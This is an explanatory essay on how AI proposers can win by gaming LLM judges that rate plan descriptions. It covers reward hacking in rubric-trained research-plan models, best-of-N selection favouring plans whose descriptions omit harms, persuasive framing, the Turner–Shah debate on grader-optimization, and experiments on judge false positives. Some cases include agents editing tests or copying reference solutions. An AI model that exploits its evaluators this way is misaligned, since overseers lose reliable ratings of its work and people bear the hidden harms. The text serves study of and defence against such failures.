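# Optimizing the description of a plan instead of its consequences

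## How a judge of proposals can reward the wording

Automated decision-making can fail by optimizing the description of a plan instead of its consequences. This can happen when one AI system writes proposals, a second system rates them from their text, and the ratings determine which proposal goes ahead or how the first system learns to write the next one. A proposal can then win because it reads well, even though carrying it out would do less good than a rival proposal, or would do harm.

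The proposer is the system that writes a plan and the text presenting it. The judge is a language model that reads this text and returns a rating. The rating stands in for idealized approval, the verdict people would give if they were well informed and had thought the matter through. Hardly anyone can collect that verdict directly, because it takes experts and time, and training a model can require thousands of verdicts. For example, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that a mathematical answer or a computer program can be checked automatically but a research plan cannot, so somebody has to judge the written plan.

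### Selection and training

A judge's ratings can influence proposals in two ways. One is best-of-N selection, in which the proposer writes N candidates for the same task and the procedure keeps the one the judge rates highest, without changing the proposer itself.

In reinforcement learning, the proposing model writes an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. A judge that supplies the reward often uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a version in which the judge receives the task, the output and one criterion, and answers true or false. The output receives the criterion's weight if the answer is true and nothing otherwise.

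Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied this method to research plans. They extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, had the model being trained write eight plans for each goal, and used a frozen copy of the original model to grade every plan. The reward was the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan touches on more rubric items and language-model judges tend to score longer answers higher. The researchers therefore penalized plans over 750 words.

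The training worked up to a point. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, although the trained model won only 36% on feasibility. But after about step 120, the grader's scores kept rising while scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in the training, stopped tracking them. Goel and colleagues suspect that superfluous detail in the later plans was fooling the grader, and they used the version from step 100 for their main results. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the experts were judging only the written text.

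The late part of that run looks like reward hacking, which means scoring higher without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the typical outcome as high-scoring and low-quality. Reward hacking can be simpler than persuading the judge. Wang and colleagues found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the grading criteria in existing datasets for training on research plans could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could raise its reward by paraphrasing the question.

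### What the rating has to track

A plan, its description, the actions that follow and their consequences are easy to confuse. The plan is the course of action under consideration. The description is the text about the plan that the judge reads, including any summary of expected effects. The actions are what people or machines do once somebody approves the plan, and the consequences are what happens in the world as a result, including effects nobody mentioned. J(description) is the judge's rating, and V(consequences) is the real value of the consequences.

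J does not have to equal V. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case: a judge that overrates every proposal by the same constant still puts them in the right order, so picking the top-rated one costs nothing. Trouble needs an error that differs between proposals. Call the error on a proposal e = J − V. If plan A is really the better of two, the judge still prefers plan B whenever

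e(B) − e(A) > V(A) − V(B),

that is, whenever the judge overrates B relative to A by more than A's real lead.

To keep the errors that small, the description has to cover the effects that would change an informed person's mind, and its forecasts have to be roughly right. The judge has to weigh those effects about as informed people would, and the actions have to match the text. All of this has to hold for more than the average proposal. It has to hold for the top-ranked ones, because those are the ones people will carry out. V also can't be observed directly. Wahi treats the true reward as an idealization that people approximate in practice with independent tests or expert review, and advises stating what the approximation measures.

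### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A water utility is choosing between two AI-written plans. Each plan's value is its net benefit to everyone affected, measured on a single scale.

| | Plan A: repair leaks | Plan B: drill wells |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the utility | +6 | +9 |
| Effect on neighboring farms | 0 | −13 |
| Real value V | +6 | −4 |
| Effects in the description | +6 | +9 |
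| Judge's rating J | 6 | 9 |

Plan A repairs leaking mains, and its description lists a benefit of 6. Plan B drills new wells, which give the water utility a benefit of 9 but lower the water table under the farms next door. Its description mentions the benefit but not the effect on the farms. Every sentence in both descriptions is true, but the judge counts only the effects it reads about, so it picks B.

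The judge's error is 0 on A and 13 on B, which is more than A's real lead of 10, so the judge picks the worse plan. If the wells' harm to the farms were 2 instead of 13, B would be worth 7, and the same incomplete text would lead to the right choice. The judge chooses wrongly only when the unmentioned harm exceeds 3.

### Four ways for the text and the result to part

The decision in the invented example went wrong because of an omitted side effect, which shows why checking each sentence for truth is too weak a safeguard. *RCMN* (2026), a paper on misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not any statement in it is false. For *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators compared passages from real corporate filings with the findings of enforcement cases and marked the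 passages that gave investors a distorted impression without being explicitly false. A typical example would be a company that credits customer demand for its growing revenue but leaves out that it booked the sales early or pushed excess stock onto distributors.

Plan B's description could also mention the farms and lose few points for it. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the description spends four paragraphs on drought security and then mentions "some seasonal adjustment in nearby groundwater," and the judge deducts 1 point for it instead of 13. Plan B then scores 8 and still wins. This is persuasive framing, in which the description includes a fact but words or places it so that the judge gives it less weight.

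Language models readily slant their wording when given a side to favor. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six true facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help the person deciding. One condition used neutral instructions, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrollment. The goal barely affected which facts the models included. Even for the worst model, the net shift in coverage was less than one fact per ten summaries. But the wording shifted by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and favorable facts tended to come earlier. These results don't show that omission is rare in proposals generally, because the models were given a list of facts to summarize, while someone writing a proposal has to think of the adverse facts first.

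*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports cases from automated code review in which good surface qualities hid serious defects. One program used up memory in a loop and would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as defensive. The second case is more worrying because the judge saw the defect and counted it as a strength. These are selected incidents, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

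A judge can be right to respond to advocacy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that decide legal disputes after reading texts by advocate models. In all eight pairings of advocate and judge, the advocate won more often when it was given the arguments from the original case, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the two advocate models. The judges were therefore responding partly to substance. Framing is a fault only when it changes the judge's rating but would not change a well-informed person's view.

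Large proposals also come with summaries, and a judge may read little else. In another version of the invented example, a technical annex to Plan B fully reports the fall in the water table, while the summary reports a gain of 9 at no cost to the utility's customers. The summary is accurate, but it misleads about the plan as a whole because it omits the fall in the water table.

Medical abstracts are a close parallel, because many clinicians read the abstract instead of the article. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 cancer-trial abstracts whose wording suggested that the treatment was beneficial, although the trial had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measure. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract. In one pair, the original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while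 the neutral version concludes that it was "not more effective." The neutral version also reports the death rates in both groups, which the original leaves out.

Human experts rated the treatment's likely benefit to patients 0.71 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when they read the slanted versions. All 22 language models showed a larger difference. The slant also persisted when the models rewrote the abstracts as plain-language summaries. Three models rated those summaries and gave the ones from slanted abstracts between 2.5 and 4.3 points more on average. Models that correctly identified the slant more than 80% of the time still showed larger differences than the experts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these differences may not carry over to a current judge, but it is worth checking whether any judge that notices a slant also discounts it.

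The remaining failure happens after the judge has finished. Suppose, in the invented example, that the utility approves Plan A, but the contractor then repairs only the leaks that are cheap to reach, so the benefit is 2 instead of 6. The description was complete and fair, but the contractor didn't follow it, and the judge could not have predicted this by reading the text more closely.

### Why no one has to intend it

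All of this can look like dishonesty on the proposer's part, and sometimes it may be, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose the invented utility's proposer writes ten drafts of Plan B by ordinary random sampling. Seven mention the farms, and three don't, only because they used the space to describe pumps. A judge that takes each text at face value rates the seven at −4 and the three at 9, so best-of-ten selection returns one of the three. The selection step conceals the information about the farms by discarding the drafts that disclosed it, even though no draft was written to conceal it.

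The same filter acts on framing and summaries. It also favors vagueness about execution, because a draft that leaves the awkward steps open gives the judge less to object to and the contractor more freedom. If reinforcement learning then rewards the winning drafts, the proposer learns to write such drafts more often. Wahi makes the general point that an optimizer can exploit a judge's weakness without representing it, since preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough.

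The clearest evidence for the effect of selection alone comes from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, with the underlying model unchanged, picking the highest-scoring of N candidate actions increasingly favors actions with over-optimistic scores as N grows.

Wahi's report describes a production system in which a loop rewrote an AI reviewer's instructions to raise its score with a language-model judge. The loop arrived at instructions to word each explanation with keywords the judge favored. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision in finding defects did not change. Nobody had told the loop to target those keywords. However, the component that rewrote the instructions was itself a language model working from diagnoses of failed cases, so this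 was not blind filtering.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% for the other. The first increase is 57% in relative terms but only about half a percentage point in absolute terms. In a parallel test with social media posts, disinformation more than doubled for one model and fell for the other. Selection for appeal usually led to less accurate text in these experiments, but not always, and each choice was between only two candidates.

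*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It examined software agents whose steps a selector model chose from several candidates. A reviewing model found reward hacking, such as editing the tests or copying from the reference solution, in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and selection did not significantly raise the rate. Those tasks ended with tests of the finished work, so a step that merely looked good to the selector did not count as a success unless the work passed. The invented utility has no finished work to test when it chooses between leaks and wells.

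## Estimating how far selection by description can mislead

Raising N gives the judge more good plans to choose from, but also more overstated descriptions that could mislead it. Which effect is larger depends on how the overstatement is distributed among the proposals, and a small statistical model gives the condition for each outcome.

Take a pool of proposals for one task and measure each plan's real value V in standard deviations from the pool's average, so V has mean 0 and variance 1. The judge sees J = V + e, where e is the description's overstatement, with standard deviation s and correlation r with V. A large s means that some descriptions overstate their plans much more than others do. A negative r means that worse plans tend to be overstated more. V and e are both normally distributed, and e averages zero because a constant overstatement would not change the ranking.

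The ratings then have variance 1 + 2rs + s². Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The winner's expected rating is m(N) times the standard deviation of the ratings. To turn that rating into real value, multiply it by the average change in V per point of J, which is (1 + rs)/(1 + 2rs + s²). The result is

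expected real value of the best of N = m(N) × (1 + rs) / √(1 + 2rs + s²).

The table works this out for two invented pools.

| | s = 1, r = 0: looks worth | is worth | s = 2, r = −0.6: looks worth | is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.48 | −0.19 |
| Best of 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.04 | −0.31 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.23 | −0.40 |

In the first pool, overstatement varies as much as real value does and is unrelated to it. A perfect judge choosing from 100 plans would get 2.51. The actual judge's errors lose about 30% of that gain, but choosing from more plans still helps. In the second pool, the winner is worth less than a plan picked at random, and its value falls as N grows. It is also rated higher than the first pool's winner, so someone who saw only the ratings would think the second pool was better.

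### Hiding a cost instead of avoiding it

Selection does harm when 1 + rs is negative, which means rs is below −1. Because V has variance 1, rs is the average change in overstatement for each unit of real value. So selection does harm when a plan that is one unit worse is, on average, overstated by more than one extra unit. Since r can't go below −1, this requires s to be greater than 1.

This happens whenever hiding a harm is easier than avoiding it. Suppose, in the invented water example, that the proposer could also write Plan C, which drills fewer wells and leaves the farms unharmed. Plan C is worth 4 and its description scores 4, while Plan B is worth −4 and its description scores 9. Choosing B over C loses 8 in real value and adds 13 in overstatement, or about 1.6 units of overstatement for each unit of value lost.

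More generally, suppose a shortcut brings a visible benefit b and a larger harm h, and the description leaves out the harm. Real value falls by h − b while overstatement rises by h, so the overstatement grows by more than the value shrinks. Disclosing part of the harm may not fix this, because the judge still prefers the shortcut if the description conceals more than 1 − b/h of the harm. That threshold is about 62% for Plan B against Plan C.

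An omitted harm that brings no visible benefit lowers V and raises e by the same amount, so it doesn't change the rating, and selection neither favors nor avoids it. Selection favors a harm when a plan must cause it to gain a benefit the judge can see. Across a whole pool, rs can fall below −1 only if such trade-offs account for much of the difference between plans. If the plans also differ a lot in ordinary competence, and the descriptions show it, that variation moves rs back toward zero.

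Some omissions are hard to avoid even for a proposer that is trying to be helpful. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building powerful AI as a tool that, like Google Maps, works out a plan and leaves the decision to a person. The tool would show the person the plan with a summary of its likely effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that year that choosing what to include in the summary is harder for such a tool than for a route planner. Drivers care about a few things, such as travel time and tolls, which a programmer can list in advance. A plan with wide effects has far more consequences than anyone can read about, so the tool has to pick the ones that matter to people, which requires it to already understand much of what people value.

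Yudkowsky's point doesn't rule out tools for narrow questions. The invented utility, for example, could list the effects that matter for most leak repairs. But his point implies that when a judge asks for a summary, the proposer does part of the judge's work, and mistakes in choosing what to summarize become part of e.

### The optimizer's curse

In the first pool, the ratings are right on average, but the winner falls 1.77 short of its rating. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. When someone chooses the option with the highest of several unbiased but noisy estimates, that option will on average be worse than its estimate, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. This matters even with few options. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, the highest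 estimate will average about 0.85.

The curse by itself is a reason to expect disappointment, but not to stop selecting. In the first pool, choosing the top-rated plan is still the best use of the ratings. Selection does worse in the second pool because the rating errors are negatively correlated with the plans' real value.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. In the model with r = 0, this means dividing each rating by 1 + s². If all the ratings are equally reliable, the forecast becomes more modest but the order stays the same. The order can change if some descriptions are easier to verify than others. A rating of 3 based on vague claims (s = 2) shrinks to 0.6, while a rating of 2 based on well-documented effects (s = 0.5) shrinks to 1.6. The adjustment therefore gives proposers a reason to make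 their claims easier to verify.

The correction's accuracy depends on its assumptions about error. Suppose somebody knows that s = 2 in the second pool but assumes that r = 0. They divide the winner's rating of 4.04 by 5 and expect a gain of 0.81, but the plan is worth −0.31.

### Rare disasters and narrower searches

With normal distributions, more selection either helps at every N or hurts at every N. In real pools, it can help at some N and hurt at others, because the errors among the few top-rated proposals can be very different from those among the rest.

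In another invented pool, 99% of drafts have accurate descriptions and values that follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% resemble Plan B: each is worth −4, but its description scores 9. If one of these is among the N drafts, it wins. The winner's expected value peaks at about 1.0 around N = 10, then falls to −0.2 at N = 50 and −1.6 at N = 100. Over the whole pool, overstatement rises by only about 0.45 for each unit of value lost, far less than the condition for harm requires. Someone who measured this average relationship on random drafts and put it into the formula would conclude that a larger N was safe.

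Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described a far more extreme version of this problem in 2014. He imagined a malicious AI that could only design possible futures and show them to people, who would approve or reject them. Such an AI would look for a "siren world," a future that seems irresistibly attractive on inspection but is actually terrible. Armstrong then argued that if siren worlds are possible at all, a search through every possible future would also find them, even without a malicious AI.

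He thought a related danger was more likely. A "marketing world" contains no deliberately hidden evil, but it ranks first because everything in it serves to impress the inspector. A good future is unlikely to rank that high, because the people in it don't devote their lives to showing how happy they are. He thought adding inspection stages wouldn't solve this. If the procedure uses a summary, then an automated check, then a human look, the search finds whatever does best against all three together.

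Armstrong acknowledges that his argument depends on an enormous search, and he proposes searching less hard. One way is to set a standard for an acceptable world and pick at random among those that meet it, though a reader suggested taking the first acceptable one. Another is to limit the options to the roughly 33 million possible worlds defined by 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, which he thought were too few to be likely to include a marketing world. But a small random sample may not contain a good world either.

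The remedy of taking the first draft that reaches a minimum rating works quite well in the invented pool, as long as the minimum is modest. The table shows the results.

| Minimum rating | Accepted drafts that hide a disaster | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.19 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 88% | −3.14 |

A minimum of 1 beats best-of-N selection at any N. A minimum of 3 is a disaster, because almost no honest draft reaches it.

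The objection to narrower searches is that their safety depends on where the options come from. Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, argued in a comment on Alex Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that considering only two or three plans brings no safety in itself, because something had to generate those plans, and they are presumably not random. The invented pool illustrates his point. If training against the judge has raised the share of disasters from 1% to 20%, even the modest minimum of 1 gives an average value of about −1.9. Armstrong had set a similar condition for his 25 decisions, that none of the options could itself be an AI optimizing for the inspectors' criteria.

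### Proposers that aim at the rating

None of these calculations assumes that the proposer is trying to score well with the judge. Whether it is matters a great deal, and people who otherwise share the same worries disagree about this.

In 2014, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI could deliberately aim at approval. His approval-directed agent takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Because the overseer rates actions instead of final outcomes, nobody has to write down a complete goal for the agent in advance. Christiano expected the design's failures to be mild. If the agent turned out smarter than the overseer expected, it would be unable to use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and people could correct that by trial and error.

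Turner thinks this would go badly wrong if the agent were clever and had many possible actions. He calls the general pattern grader-optimization, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's goal is a high evaluation. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor then wants high estimates, and it has a use for diamonds only while producing them is the easiest way to get high estimates. If some plan would fool the grader into returning an enormous estimate, the actor would want to find that plan.

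He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about how she evaluates his work, and the other cares about working hard. They behave alike at first. As the first child gets cleverer, he studies how his mother forms her opinions and discovers ways to impress her that have nothing to do with schoolwork. The second child may misjudge how to work hard, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool anyone.

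Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, not derived from data. He also advises against adding more graders to patch the scheme, because the actor would still be working against them. He expects little trouble of this kind when the set of possible actions is tiny. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find texts that exploit the overseer. A proposer that writes descriptions of plans has at least that many options.

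His argument is about the goals a trained system ends up with, which he separates from how it was trained. Rewarding a model for high ratings changes the model but doesn't necessarily make high ratings its goal. Its goal might instead be good plans, or something else that went along with reward during training. Somebody who considers a few plans and picks the one that feels best isn't a grader-optimizer either. So his central argument doesn't cover best-of-N selection from an ordinary proposer, but he also warns against any scheme that needs an adequate evaluation of every plan an AI can come up with, and that warning does cover it.

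### The replies to Turner

Shah agreed that the argument against grader-optimization was important, but he disputed the conclusion that people should give up grader-optimization. Nearly every proposal he knew of that seemed to have a chance of helping relies on people for information about what is good and lets that information influence which plans an AI selects. This process can go wrong in any of them. A child taught to love hard work may come to love difficult challenges, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. If a trainer rewards a plan because the pictures of diamonds it produced looked real, the AI may learn to value pictures of diamonds. An AI with slightly wrong values would pursue them with all its ability, just as a grader-optimizer pursues the grader's mistakes.

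Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers without loving them in exactly the right way, and a person's values can shift somewhat without disaster. He added that an AI that truly values diamonds will make them, but an actor that wants high ratings may not, even if its grader truly cares about diamonds. Another commenter said that a grader scheme faces the same risk of learning the wrong target, plus the risk that the grader is fooled.

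Shah didn't think counting the problems settled the matter, because their sizes could be very different. He argued that a grader only needs to be robust enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. He also expected the methods that make evaluation more reliable to be the same ones needed to instill values properly, so solving the problem of instilling values would mostly solve the problem of evaluation. He said it wasn't obvious to him which approach would work better in practice.

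Turner and Shah were comparing different things. Turner compares the designs on the assumption that training has produced the intended motive, and his case is strong if that assumption holds. Shah compares what training is likely to produce, which matters more to someone setting up a judge, because they can't install a motive directly. Turner's argument still gives that person a reason not to tell the proposer how the judge scores or instruct it to maximize the score, since doing so invites the search for errors that he describes.

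The other main reply was that planning may be too useful to give up. A commenter on an earlier Turner essay observed that people will generate several plans and pick the best because it works, and that AI systems may learn to do this internally. Nobody has a safe substitute with the same benefits, so somebody has to make planning itself safe. Turner replied that he objects to making an evaluation the goal, not to planning itself. He conceded that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

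Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan might outcompete one whose developer avoids this kind of search. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches through every plan must spend effort defending its judgment against the deceptive ones. He thought a sensible agent would leave large parts of the search space unexplored. Dai asked whether such an agent would still choose the highest-scoring plan from the part it did explore, and noted that people who consider only a few ideas still fall for scams and cults.

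Dai also compared the problem to grantmaking. Charitable funders receive applications written to appeal to them, and they try to make their evaluation harder to fool rather than concluding that it is hopeless. Turner agreed that this is the right response to applicants who already exist, but said that someone designing applicants from scratch should not design them to seek the funder's approval. A water utility that buys its proposer from a supplier is mostly in the funder's position, while a company that trains its own can choose whether to design it to seek the evaluator's approval.

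### What to estimate before choosing N

The first quantity to estimate is how much the proposals differ in real value. If they are all about equally good, s is large relative to their differences even when the descriptions are fairly accurate, and a high N mostly selects for flattering text. Even with a perfect judge, going from 10 drafts to 100 adds less than one standard deviation of real value, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7.

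The designer then needs independent assessments of some proposals from people who investigate the effects instead of relying on the description. The designer can use these assessments to estimate s and r, but will underestimate s if the assessors share the judge's blind spots. A more useful figure is how much real value rises with each extra point of rating near the top of the range. If this is close to zero or negative, a larger N will not improve the real value of the selected proposal, whatever the average rise per point across the whole pool.

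An audit should spend most of its effort on winners. In the invented pool with 1% disasters, an auditor would have to examine about 300 random drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. If the auditor instead ran best-of-50 selection ten times and examined the ten winners, about four would be disasters on average, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. The audit has to use the N the designer intends to use, because winners can look fine at N = 10 but not at N = 50.

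Training length is harder to set because training changes the drafts the proposer writes, so the values of s and r measured on the original proposer describe drafts it no longer produces. Training can also raise ratings much further than sampling does. If ratings are normally distributed, a designer would need to sample about 3.5 million drafts to expect one that scores five standard deviations above average, but a trained model may reach that level routinely. The designer therefore has to repeat the independent assessment at intervals during training and keep the last version for which real value was still rising along with the rating. Goel and colleagues did something similar when they used an earlier version of their model, although their check used another model to judge the written plans.

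The remaining quantity to estimate is the worst loss that the description could conceal. If a bad choice costs a little money and the utility can reverse it, a few overstated drafts in the pool may be tolerable. But if the wells could permanently lower a neighbor's water table, the utility needs a smaller N, a modest acceptance standard, or an investigation of the winning draft before anyone drills.

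## Testing a judge on tasks where the right answer is known

A designer can rarely get enough independent assessments of plans to learn how a judge behaves under optimization pressure. This is easier to study on math problems and programming tasks, where an answer key or automatic tests show which answers are right. The designer hides the key or tests from the judge and from the model that writes the answers, selects answers the judge rates highly or trains the model to produce them, and only then checks the answers against the key or tests.

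The results can be plotted on one graph, with optimization pressure on the horizontal axis, such as N in best-of-N selection or the number of training rounds. One line shows the judge's pass rate, which is the share of answers it accepts, and the other shows accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. If both lines rise, optimizing against the judge is improving the answers. If only the pass rate rises, the answers are becoming more likely to pass but not more likely to be right. The keyword gaming that Wahi reported would show this second pattern, since the pass rate more than tripled while precision stayed the same.

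### What to measure

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) ran this test on models trained against their own ratings and tracked three quantities. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Discrimination is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the false-positive rate, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The judge-truth gap is the pass rate minus accuracy.

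If a is accuracy, t is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f is the false-positive rate, then

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

In Zhou's main experiment, before any training, 20.9% of the answers were right (a). The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers (t) and 65.1% of the wrong ones (f). It accepted 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716 of all answers, and about 72% of those it accepted were wrong. A designer who tested the judge only on right answers would have thought it worked well, because it accepted nearly all of them.

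### Training against the judge

The task was GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and then rated them without seeing the answer key. Training paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and made the model more likely to write answers like the accepted one. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off.

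After two rounds of this, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy stayed at about 0.20, so the original judge was accepting far more wrong answers. These answers were shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, whereas the late plans in Goel and colleagues' early runs were longer and more padded.

Zhou also repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, keeping everything else the same. The gap did not grow, and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict rather than from the training method.

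An obvious precaution is to use a different judge. The table shows what share of the model's wrong answers each of several judges accepted before and after training, in the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B, from another developer | 0.76 | 0.92 |
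| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The other judges had no part in the training, but they also accepted the new wrong answers more often. According to Zhou, every judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks, and an answer that looks plausible to one model tends to look plausible to the others. Using the three-model panel as the training reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. This fits Turner's advice against trying to fix a scheme by adding graders, though all of these judges are small by 2026 standards.

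The effect also varied from run to run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. If that is the true frequency, a designer who runs the test once has a 40% chance of missing the problem, and one who runs it five times has about a 1% chance.

### When the gap is small

The gap was much smaller where the model was usually right.

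| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, math, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, math, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but it follows directly from the definition, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The experiment showed that the gap came close to this ceiling when accuracy was low. The reported gap of 0.74 is therefore largely due to the weakened model, and a model that gets most answers right would have a smaller one.

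But a judge can be easy to fool even when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the trained model's wrong answers. Wrong answers were so rare that this hardly affected the gap. When accepting one wrong answer could do serious harm, the false-positive rate is a better measure than the gap.

Accuracy can also be low when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. On recent programming problems, Zhou let an even smaller model reason normally, and 30% of its programs were correct. Before any training or selection, the model judged its own programs and overestimated that share by about 28 percentage points.

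### Choosing among close rivals

Selection widened the gap on the same programming problems even without training the model. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let the judge choose. The gap rose from 0.20 with a single program per problem to 0.59 with the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge reduced the final gap to 0.38. With Llama as the judge, changing the instructions from strict to lenient raised the gap on the same programs from −0.11 to +0.72.

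Many teams check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a large collection of answers, which can badly overstate how well it will choose. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 user prompts with four candidate answers each and had GPT-5 rate every answer from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores. To see what this was worth in practice, Landesberg calculated

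recovery = (value of the judge's pick − value of a random pick) / (value of the best answer − value of a random pick).

Recovery was 21%, so the judge's choices captured about a fifth of the possible improvement. The overall correlation looked better because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores largely matched the reference scores on that difference. This doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a judge could agree with experts that drought plans are generally weaker than billing-software plans and still pick the wrong drought plan.

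Ties were another cause. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg's example has four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and worth 0.74 on average, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% when there were only two candidates, but it did worse than separate scores when there were four and the computation used was strictly accounted for. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. A useful test therefore needs candidates as close in quality as those the judge will face in use.

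These figures measure agreement with stored scores, which are only a proxy for quality. They also depend heavily on the judge. On a smaller sample, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the same judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and counted the candidate's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate's answer throughout.

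A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 0.07 here. A rate of 0.719 is about ten times that limit, so the judge that supposedly solved each problem itself must have been relying on the candidate's answer, which Zhou calls anchoring. Hiding that answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

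The remedy also worked during training. When the reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the reward inflation, but the model's accuracy on math problems stayed about the same.

The comparison may overstate the value of independence, because some of the improvement may come from having more room to reason. Zhou's ordinary judge had to reply within 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and give its score before its explanation, which left little room to work out a solution. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems blind could reason at length first.

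Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first raised the best-of-16 gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, it lowered the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

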